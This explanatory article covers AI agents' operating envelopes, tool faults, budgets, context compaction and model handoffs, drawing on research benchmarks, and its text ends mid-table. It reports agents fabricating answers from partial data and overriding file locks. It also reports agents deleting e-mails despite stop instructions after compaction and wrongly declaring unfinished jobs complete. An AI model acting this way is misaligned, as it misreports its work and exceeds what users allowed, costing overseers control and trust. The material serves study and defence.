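# Keeping AI agents within their validated operating envelope during unusual transitions

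## What an operating envelope is and what testing an agent establishes

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which its makers or operators intend it to work. Engineers have long defined such envelopes for aircraft and, more recently, for self-driving cars, and researchers and companies now want them for AI agents. An agent here is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools. Tools are outside programs the model can use, such as a database query or an e-mail service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an agent differs from a chatbot answering a single question because it works in a loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

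Teams normally test an agent before giving it real work, usually under good conditions, with working tools, money left in the budget and someone watching. In use, any of these conditions can fail partway through a job. The agent may well carry on, even though it was tested under conditions that no longer hold. Keeping an agent inside its operating envelope means noticing such a change and having decided beforehand what the agent may still do.

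### Envelopes for aircraft and cars

Engineers measure the stress on an aircraft by the load factor, n = L/W, the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. In straight and level flight n is 1, and it rises in a tight turn or a sharp pull-up. Plotted against airspeed, the permissible values of n form a closed outline called the V-n diagram. Structural strength sets the top edge, beyond which the aircraft may bend permanently. The slow edge depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to produce the same lift, and past a certain angle the wing stalls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002), the US rule for airliners, an aircraft must meet its strength requirements at each combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the outline, so separate lists of safe speeds and safe loads would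 not be enough.

The envelope's outline also depends on the aircraft, its weight and its altitude, according to Touring Machine Company's *Vg Diagram*, a reprint from the US aviation regulator's handbook for pilots. At very high altitude, the speed at which the wing begins to stall is so close to the speed at which shock waves begin to shake it that a turn or a gust can carry the aircraft past either limit. A pilot can therefore hold an ordinary speed and climb out of the envelope. Test pilots also use "envelope" more narrowly, for the part of the design's capability that flights have already demonstrated, and that sense matters most for agents.

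The car industry's counterpart to an operating envelope is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, light and surrounding traffic. A parallel UN regulation is still pending and will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

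A system is easier to assure when its operating domain is narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of driving on motorways or in traffic jams, which is easier than driving in city streets. But a car assured only for motorways must disengage elsewhere, so it has to recognise whether it is on one. Its assurance therefore depends partly on evidence that it does this accurately enough.

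The car model fits agents badly in one respect. An ODD describes the world outside the vehicle, so the official guidance to the new driving rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers the domain under one heading and performance in critical and failure situations under others. A car with a dead camera on a sunny motorway is still within its domain but has a fault. This division is hard to maintain for an agent, because its tools are both how it observes its environment and part of that environment. A database that returns yesterday's records could be treated as either a failed sensor or a change in the agent's surroundings. An agent's envelope therefore has to include the condition of its tools.

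### The envelope of an agent, with an example

An agent's operating envelope is a set of conditions on the model version, the tools and their health, the permissions, the remaining resources, the supervision and the type of task. The agent is inside the envelope only while all of these conditions hold at once.

Much of this list has a precedent in banking. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, argue that a claim of reliability should attach to one particular deployment and never to a product. They identify a deployment by its model and version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the time at which all this was in force. The scope of the claim is then a tuple,

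S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C),

where D is the deployment, T its degree of autonomy, O its operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the classes of action it may and may not take, and C the controls around it. If the agent operates outside any one element, the claim ceases to hold. Budgets appear in this scheme among the controls, and tool failures among the scenarios for testing. They get lines of their own in the list above because they behave differently in time. A job description usually lasts for a whole run, whereas a tool's health or the money left can change between one step and the next.

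In an invented example, a company uses an agent to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one in batches of 1,000. The agent has four tools: a reader that fetches records from the old database, a writer that adds them to the new one, a checker that compares the two databases, and a remover that deletes copied records from the old one. The agent can spend at most $300, and a human must approve every deletion.

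| Condition | What the company's trials covered | One way of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed version with one set of instructions | The supplier retires the version and sends calls to its successor |
| Tools and their health | All four answer within five seconds, from current data | The checker reads a copy of the new database that is an hour old |
| Permissions | Read the old database, write to the new one, delete only after approval | An administrator renews the account with a broader role that can delete freely |
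| Remaining resources | At least $40 left at the start of each batch | Repeated retries use up the money in the middle of a batch |
| Supervision | The approver looks at sample records and answers within 15 minutes | The approver goes offline while a deletion is waiting |
| Type of task | Customer records with a known layout | A batch turns out to contain payment disputes |

The middle column describes the validated envelope, the part of the operating envelope for which there is test evidence of acceptable behaviour. It may be much smaller than the full operating envelope. For example, if the company intends the agent to run overnight as well but tested it only in office hours with the approver at a desk, night work is inside the operating envelope but outside the validated one. Hsu and colleagues make the same distinction in their levels of assurance. A profile compiled from documents and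 settings, without executing anything, can support only the statement "This is what we believe we have deployed". After the institution has run its own tests, the statement becomes "No critical control failure under the conditions we tested".

That second statement is about as much as testing can establish, and it is weaker than it sounds. Capability is often measured as success under given conditions, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that in many settings what counts is consistent success over repeated trials. A language model can respond differently to the same task, so one good run is weak evidence of reliability. In the most critical systems, engineers aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing alone cannot support such a figure. Supporting it requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works,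 which they consider infeasible for machine learning. An engineer who has loaded a wing at a few points can calculate what happens between them, but nobody can do that for a language model with comparable confidence. A good result with a healthy checker therefore gives the company little evidence about how the same agent will do with a stale one, though it may do well.

### Capability, permission and training data

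People often misunderstand the validated envelope, most often by confusing it with what the agent is able to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on the safe deployment of agents, gives the example of a hospital robot that may be physically able to cross a crowded corridor even though hospital policy forbids it at certain hours. The paper treats the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified subset of the possible states of the world, and once the robot leaves that subset, all the guarantees that depend on it are void, however well the robot can steer. The confusion is easier to fall into with software agents, because a capable model can improvise a way around a missing tool, and the improvisation looks like competence.

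Account settings can also permit actions outside the validated envelope. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent whose policy specifies read-only access but whose credential also allows it to write. The software will let the agent change records, and a test team that relied on the policy will not have tested what happens when it does. Some definitions make it easy to confuse permission with validation. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" as the space in which an agent is both authorised and validated to operate. Its five parts are permitted actions, subject domains, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules and a level of autonomy, and a run complies if every step respects the first four. This is a useful check on conduct, but the migration agent could copy hour-old records with valid credentials,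 in the right domain, and comply at every step unless somebody had included data freshness in the safety properties.

Training data is the remaining candidate for defining the envelope, but a case from the same paper shows why it is a poor one. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese commercial bank in shadow mode, alongside the real process but without making decisions. It handled 27 new-customer cases correctly and missed two matches against a UN sanctions list before a simulation test flagged a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Training a model on more Vietnamese names would not fix a faulty rule in the deployed system. Conversely, the migration company's home-made checker appears in no training text, yet the trials may have covered it thoroughly. One aim of the statistical methods known as out-of-distribution detection is to test whether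 an input resembles the training data, but even a perfect test of this would not show whether anyone had validated the agent's present situation.

### Why the change is harder than what follows it

A degraded state is a condition in which some part the agent relies on is missing, slow or wrong while the agent keeps running. A transition is a change of conditions during operation, such as a tool failing, a budget running out or a supervisor going offline. A tester can create a degraded state before the run begins, for example by switching off a part such as the writer, and watch what the agent does. This is useful, but it doesn't test the transition, where most of the problems arise.

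The writer could instead fail in the middle of batch 118, after copying 600 of the 1,000 records. If the agent later repeats the batch, 600 customers may appear twice. If it moves on to batch 119, 400 are missing from the new database, and if the remover then clears batch 118 from the old one, those 400 are in neither. "Writer down" is the same degraded state in both tests, but the right action now depends on what happened just before. Even stopping takes some care when a batch is half copied, as it does on a larger scale in a nuclear plant. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that completely shutting down a plant can be a complex operation, in which expert operators have to intervene according to the state of the plant and the reason for the shutdown.

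The agent's picture of the world can also be wrong. Dependability engineers distinguish a fault, the cause of trouble, from an error, an incorrect value in the system's internal state, and from a failure, a departure from the behaviour people specified or expected. Suppose the writer comes back after a minute. The fault has gone, but the agent's notes still record batch 118 as complete, and that error can cause a failure an hour later, even with every tool working. To bring the agent back inside its validated envelope, someone or something must correct the notes as well as restore the conditions in the table. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes the related point that an agent that runs for long periods and keeps information between sessions may no longer behave as it did at approval, so its accumulated state needs checking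 along with its actions.

The safeguards may be changing at the same moment. One network outage can cut off both the writer and the channel to the approver. Retries against a broken writer use up the budget, so one transition causes another. Where an agent works alone and calls for a person when in trouble, Hsu and colleagues write that "the handoff is where the risk resides". They would measure how long the person takes to acknowledge the call, how long until that person is competently in control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Supervision also changes when an approver stops reading, and no status light will show this. Hsu and colleagues want evidence that approval is real. If the logs show reviewers approving everything, they classify the deployment by how it actually runs, whatever its settings require.

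Pilots learned a version of this lesson from a fatal crash. Many had believed that below a certain airspeed, called the manoeuvring speed, no movement of the controls could break the aircraft. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed, the US regulator clarified that flying below this speed does not protect the aircraft against several large control inputs in one axis, or full inputs in more than one axis at once. Control movements that the structure can withstand individually may break it when made in quick succession.

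An agent can face too many possible transitions to test them all. If each of the six conditions has only three settings (sound, impaired, gone), there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations and 729 × 728 = 530,712 possible changes from one combination to another, each of which can happen at any step of a job. Testers have to choose which transitions to test, and the agent will encounter some that they left out.

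### Limits at the edge

A deployment's safeguards determine what happens at the edge of the envelope. A hard limit is one that the party in control cannot exceed while it is active, such as a database rule that blocks every deletion without a valid approval. A soft limit warns or resists, but the party in control can exceed it on purpose. Aircraft makers have long disagreed about which kind to use at the edge of the flight envelope. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. A fallback is the simpler behaviour that a system adopts once it has left its validated envelope. For example, the migration agent might start no new batches, mark the current one as unfinished and leave a message for the approver.

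An agent can also operate under restrictions that fall between full operation and a fallback. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a badly lit corridor stays within the hospital robot's domain as long as the robot keeps below a set speed. Similarly, the migration agent could keep working when the checker is slow by using smaller batches and making no deletions, provided the company had also tested it under those conditions.

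## What agents do when their tools fail

An explicit fault is a tool failure with an obvious sign, such as an error message or a call that never returns. In a silent fault, the tool returns data that look normal but are wrong, out of date or incomplete. A "connection refused" error from the migration agent's reader is an explicit fault. If the reader instead returns 600 of the 1,000 records in a batch and reports success, the fault is silent, and the agent will notice it only by counting the records.

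Faults can also be transient, clearing by themselves and often by the next call, or persistent, remaining however many times the agent retries. The sensible responses are to retry the call, switch to another tool that can do the same job, or stop and report the problem.

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The reader times out once: retry | The reader's login expires: switch to another approved way of reading, or stop and report |
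| Silent | One read returns 600 of 1,000 records: read the batch again and compare | The checker reads an hour-old copy: check through another tool, or stop and report |

Some explicit errors also tell the agent what to change, such as an empty required field, and the agent should then retry with a corrected call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) treats these fixable errors as a separate kind. It also warns that a timeout does not prove that an operation failed, so a retry can duplicate records, as it could with the half-copied batch 118. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), software that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. The migration agent should check what is already in the new database before it retries a write.

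### Recovery when the task is still solvable

When a test makes tools fail at random, it is hard to tell good recovery from luck. An agent that retries everything looks sensible if the tool happens to work on the next call, and an agent that made a reasonable choice may still fail the task if the tool stays down. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address this in *BENCH2ROBUST* by deciding in advance whether and how each task can be solved. Their software sits between the agent and the tools of an existing benchmark. In some runs it leaves the original route open, so retrying can work. In others it blocks one of two equivalent tools throughout, so the agent has to switch. In the rest it blocks every route, and the agent should hand the task to a person.

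The software also makes calls to unblocked tools fail at random. Each call has a 60% chance of a clean response, and nine types of failure share the other 40%. Six are explicit: a timeout, a limit on the number of requests, a server error, a login or permission error, a garbled response, and a change in the input format that the tool accepts. The other three are silent: empty fields, out-of-date values, and numbers shifted by 10 to 25%. The software injects at most five of these failures per run and at most two in a row on the same tool.

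Chen and colleagues ran seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. A small Qwen model had the largest drop, from passing 71.9% of one set of retail tasks to passing 25.2%. The single improvement came on a set of only 50 tasks and was within the noise, as were several of the smallest declines. Stronger models also got worse. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom tasks.

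These results come from a deliberately severe setting, which the paper presents as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. With 60% of responses clean and no cap on failures, a job of ten tool calls would avoid every fault only 0.6% of the time. The small Qwen model passed 21.6% of held-out retail tasks at that rate, 53.2% when 95% of responses were clean, and about 64% with no faults. All seven models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and none was among the strongest available. A more serious gap for the migration company is that Chen and colleagues did not score whether agents stopped correctly. The benchmarks they built on give no credit for recognising that a task has become impossible, so they used the runs with every route blocked only for training.

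Two remedies helped. One is a recovery memory, a block of text in the agent's instructions that lists which tools can replace which, gives rules for retrying and checking, and estimates how often tasks have ended well after each error on each tool. The estimate is

P = α / (α + β),

where α and β start from prior values and grow with the number of runs that did and did not recover. On 402 retail tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, the memory raised the small model's pass rate under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. The other remedy is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding successful runs. The trained model reached 26.4% without the memory and 40.8% with it, while its performance on healthy tools barely changed.

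The memory had an advantage that a company would seldom have, because its estimates were updated with the benchmark's result after each task. Still, a version with frozen estimates raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 37.8% on the full set of retail tasks. The more important limit is that the memory gives advice about what to do after an error, which is of little use when the agent has seen no error. It added 18 to 25 points on runs with timeouts, request limits, server errors or garbled responses, but only 2.7 on runs with stale values, and it lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points where the tool had returned false facts. Training raised the pass rate on false facts by 10.5 points.

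*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported much larger gains from training. The researchers fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 examples of failure and recovery, and had the agent look up the most similar known failure whenever it met an error. One model's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. However, a language model both simulated the tools and graded the results, and the lookup begins only after the system detects an error.

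Neither remedy covers the half-written batch 118. In Bench2Robust, an explicit failure always means the call had no effect, so a retry never duplicates anything. Chen and colleagues say they do not simulate requests that fail partway through.

### Wrong answers built on partial data

A pass rate doesn't measure how an agent fails. If the agent reports that it could not get the data, someone can fix the problem, but people may act on a confident wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment called RetryRealistic to distinguish these two kinds of failure. Its agents work with real files and access permissions, small databases and a local web server. It has eight tools, nine types of fault and 30 multi-step tasks, each with a known answer and a designed way around the fault. The researchers graded an answer as fabricated if it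 gave wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent's model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All 2,100 faulted runs | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

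Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a good recovery rate is a poor guide to what happens in the runs where the model doesn't recover.

The type of fault made a large difference to how agents failed. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with that fault there was no data to cut, so the fault had no effect. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. Their statistics support this only weakly, since fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they kept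 the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

In one task, an agent had to report total revenue. A faulty read returned half of the rows, and the agent added them up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them.

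When faults were persistent, runs in which the agent repeated a visibly failing call three or more times ended in fabrication 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% when it retried at most once. This is evidence against the explanation that agents retry until they are nearly out of steps and then make something up. When data was partial or garbled, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it more often might not have helped, though, because the faulty tool was set to return the same damaged data each time. The agent would have needed another source to compare with.

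Instructing agents never to invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate only from 17.3% to 13.7%. Most of the improvement came after explicit errors, while with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up half a table is following the instruction as far as it can tell. Having agents write out their reasoning before each action seemed to help, since fabrication rose to 25.6% when the researchers removed this step.

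In tasks where agents were denied access to a file, the researchers normally stopped them from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek's rate of correct recovery rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could often unlock the file itself. The benchmark counts this as success, but in a company somebody may have locked the file on purpose.

### A monitor that checks the answer

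Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second, stronger model as a monitor. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and may send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, a series of checks runs, mostly in ordinary code:

1. For totals, averages and counts, the code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. For other answers, it looks for the main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
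3. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
4. The monitoring model then judges only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

After an objection, the agent may revise its answer once. The order matters because an earlier version just asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, and of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

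With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor was least effective on partial data, the fault that caused the most fabrication. There the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version using the code checks alone did not lower it at all. The monitor starts only after an error, and a shortened table produces none, so in 224 of 324 such runs it never acted. The final checks miss the mistake too, because code that recalculates revenue from the half-table also gets 32,000. To catch it, the code would need a fact from outside the response, such as the number of rows the table should have.

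### Whether other tests agree

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) directly measured how often agents notice a failed tool call. Six models, half of them reasoning models trained to deliberate before answering, worked through 24 multi-step tasks in which one tool call failed. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the call returned an explicit error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials in which the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault. The type of explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed input) made almost no difference.

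Silent faults are harder to notice than other faults, but they are not always the ones that stop a task. In Kraishan's trials, a wrong value barely changed the final state of the agent's environment, and only a missing tool clearly did. Similarly, in Bench2Robust, the small Qwen model passed 33.8% of runs with false facts but 6.2% of runs with server errors. In both tests, the silently faulty call still did its work, and only the data it returned were wrong. In the migration, however, the agent writes what it has read into another database, so a silent fault can put wrong data there.

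Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested stronger models on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tool faults are either explicit or silent, and either transient or persistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with healthy tools, 49% with transient explicit faults and 27% with persistent explicit faults, where stopping properly counted as success if no other route existed. With silent faults, whether transient or persistent, it completed about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed much the same pattern. Size alone is unlikely to fix this soon. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery.

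Prompting agents to watch for tool failures helped in one study but not in another. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues told the models that tools might fail and how to recover, and Gemini's success on transient silent faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. Kraishan added one line asking the agent to check each result, and it had no measurable effect. The ToolMaze warning was more specific than Kraishan's line, and some ToolMaze faults are easier to spot, such as a negative number of items in stock. Even with the warning, recovery from silent faults was on average 37 points lower than from explicit ones.

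The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action more often. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning increased fabrication. Both findings can be true, because Kraishan compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same model. Kraishan's measure also depends on what the agent writes, so a model that spotted a fault in its hidden reasoning but didn't mention it would count as not having noticed.

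*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases with a single tool call each, which makes the source of a failure easier to identify. Average success was 97.9% under normal conditions, 91.8% when the researchers altered tool names and descriptions, and 45.5% when they altered the returned data. Missing evidence was the hardest variation, with 14.2% success, but models had to give the original answer to succeed and got no credit for saying that the evidence was insufficient. A human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in only 35% of a sample of the most heavily damaged cases. The models handled explicit faults much better, and correctly judged whether a failed call was worth retrying in 94.9% of cases.

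When a tool fails without reporting an error, the data it returns sometimes reveals the fault. In a test from *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three agents reported it as current, while the other two noticed the year and found a more recent figure. All five agents did worst in the category of tests where tools returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) likewise attributes failures more to poor diagnosis and recovery than to a shortage of tool calls or computation.

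An agent that notices an explicit error may still respond wrongly. Woo and colleagues found that when the right response to a transient error was to repeat the call, five of six open-weight models did so in at most 37% of cases. They also ran a coding agent on six tasks for which a data service refused access. With the error in its usual place among the tool results, a smaller Qwen model reported the problem in 67% of runs and a larger one in 50%. In 33% and 50% of runs respectively, the agent wrote a file of results that it could only have made up. When the software restated the error in a new message with a sentence on what to do, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can improve how agents respond to explicit errors without changing the model.

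### Results on newer models

The newest models in these tests are three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Dip and colleagues examined along with seven open-weight models. The researchers first looked for silent faults in 15 public research APIs, which programs use to request data from a service, and found that 11 had at least one. The most common fault was ignoring a misspelled filter. The service then counted every record that met the other conditions, reported success, and returned a number up to 691 times too large.

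In their main test, an agent had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, while the service silently mishandled the request. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. With no fault, the three were right in 92.1% of runs on average. Part of this poor result comes from the design, since the service returned only a number and the number looked normal. To discover the fault, an agent had to send further queries and compare the answers. For two conditions A and B, a correct service must satisfy

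N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose there are 300 French customers and the service ignores a second condition, that the account is active. It will return 300 for active French customers and 300 for inactive ones, which cannot both be right if there are only 300 in total.

Agents often reported suspect numbers even when given this evidence. In tests on the open-weight models, another model that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulted runs, but the agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of the flagged runs. A warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, but Terra still gave a wrong count in 53.9% of runs and Luna in 63.2%. When Dip and colleagues instead asked the three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but correct answers on fault-free tasks dropped to 20.4%,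 apparently because the models refused to answer.

The method that worked for every model was to have the software running the tool calls withhold any number that failed the check, rather than let the model decide. Wrong answers fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the GPT-5.6 models. However, the user usually got no number at all when there was a fault, and the method cannot catch faults that leave the sums consistent.

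### Which faults an agent can be left to notice

An agent can usually be relied on to notice when a call times out, a login fails or a tool disappears, but over a long job it may miss some of these faults. If ten explicit faults occurred during the migration and the agent noticed each one independently at Kraishan's rate of 91.3%, it would notice all ten only about 40% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the company should still have its software record every error and block unsafe retries of writes.

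A system should not rely on its agent to notice data that are incomplete, stale, or wrong but plausible. Visible clues, such as an old date or an impossible value, and specific warnings improved detection, but neither brought it close to the rate for explicit errors. Researchers planted the faults in all these agent tests, so the exact rates may not carry over to real outages, but the direction of the results is consistent enough to act on. If a tool that reads records returns 600 and reports success, a line of code that checks for the expected 1,000 is a better safeguard than the agent's judgement.

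## Resource shortages, partial shutdowns and live incidents

An agent can leave its validated operating envelope even when all its tools are working, for example if it runs short of memory, money or time, or if a different model takes over its work halfway through. These changes often produce no error message. Even when one does, the agent may respond in a way that makes the problem worse.

The resources most likely to run out during a long job are space in the context window, calls allowed under a rate limit, money, time and disk space. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). A rate limit caps the number of calls a service accepts in a given period.

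| Resource | What usually happens at the limit | Possible effect on the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The software replaces older text with a summary | The rule about approving deletions disappears |
| Token or money budget | The software ends the run at whatever step it has reached | Batch 121 is half written |
| Time limit | The run ends, perhaps with money left | An approved deletion has not yet happened |
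| Rate limit | The service refuses calls for a while | Retries use up time and money |
| Disk space | Writes fail, sometimes partway through a file | The log stops while the copying goes on |

The tests of tool failures cover rate-limit refusals, which are explicit, transient faults. There seems to be little research on full disks, but there is much more evidence on context windows and budgets.

### Context limits

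An agent that reads files and tool results for hours will eventually fill its context window. The software running it then usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the older text and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Agents can start making errors before the window is full. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a way of organising teams of coding agents, reports that one agent began inventing parts of the code it was working on at 180,000 tokens, close to its limit of about 200,000. It suggests an alert at 70% of the limit.

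Compaction does little harm to task scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long coding and research tasks and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, but an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 on reproducing research papers at the higher thresholds and 0.38 at the lowest. The agents could recover most of what they lost by rereading the files that held their work.

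Rules are different, because they may exist only in the text that the software discards. In one of the benchmarks, agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A company that judged compaction only by whether the agent finished its tasks would not detect these losses.

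*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules that are lost when their context is compacted into a summary. Seven models received a rule, such as not sending e-mail outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that conflicted with the rule. With the full text in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. Among 81 runs examined more closely, models broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made the problem worse. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

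Compaction increased violations of a company's own policies the most, by 50 points. The increase was only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many frameworks leave out of compaction. Adding the rule back after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, also worked.

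In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to delete and to take no action until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. It kept issuing commands to clear old e-mail while she told it to stop. The diagnosis is Yue's own, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows the same sequence in a test, where an agent deleted ten e-mails after a summary dropped the words "Don't act until I tell you to". Yue's trial on the small inbox had not validated how the agent would behave after compaction.

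### Budgets and time limits

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave ten models jobs of 2.6 to 5.6 million items, such as extracting product details from shop listings. Each run had ten hours and five million tokens, and the agent could check at any time how much was left. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended because the tokens ran out, and in 8 of those the agent had not delivered its answer file. Four of those eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, the agent referred to monitoring the budget in its summarized reasoning, then started a script that made thousands of calls to the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

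Some of these agents were close to a good result. When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, Claude Opus 5's average score on detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. A tool had shown it the first 49 lines of the input, with a notice that more followed. It answered those 49 and marked the job complete.

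Agents are poor at predicting whether they will finish a task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, then replayed each run to the same model and asked at every step how much more budget it needed, or whether success was now impossible. In all four test environments, every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. The predictions were still useful, because stopping at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

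For money, a simple projection was often about as accurate as the model's estimate. If the first k of N steps have cost C, the projected cost of the rest is

R = (C / k) × N − C.

This works best when the steps are alike, as batches of 1,000 records should be.

Other agents stop too early. In Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues' *Lost in Context* (2026), models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, sometimes gave up, wrongly claiming that the answer would exceed their token limit. This explained 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so the problem may be fading. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents often stopped with much of their tool-call allowance unused. When the software displayed the remaining allowance after every call, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered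 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly with an allowance of 10 calls per tool. Without the display, it needed an allowance of 100 to reach 12.6%.

Showing an agent its remaining budget automatically may work better than letting it look the budget up, as Sonthalia and colleagues did, but the tasks and models were too different to be sure. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes software that reports the budget to the agent each time another tenth is used and, at nine tenths, instructs it to finish immediately with its best answer so far. This suits question answering, but a half-copied batch isn't a usable result, so the migration agent would need to receive the instruction to finish between batches.

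### A different model takes over

A supplier may retire a model during a job, or the software may switch to a cheaper one when money runs low. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) swapped models at seven different points while the models were fixing real software bugs. The second model always inherited the edited files, and in some runs also the full history of what the first model had done.

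| Who did the work | Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
|---|---|---|
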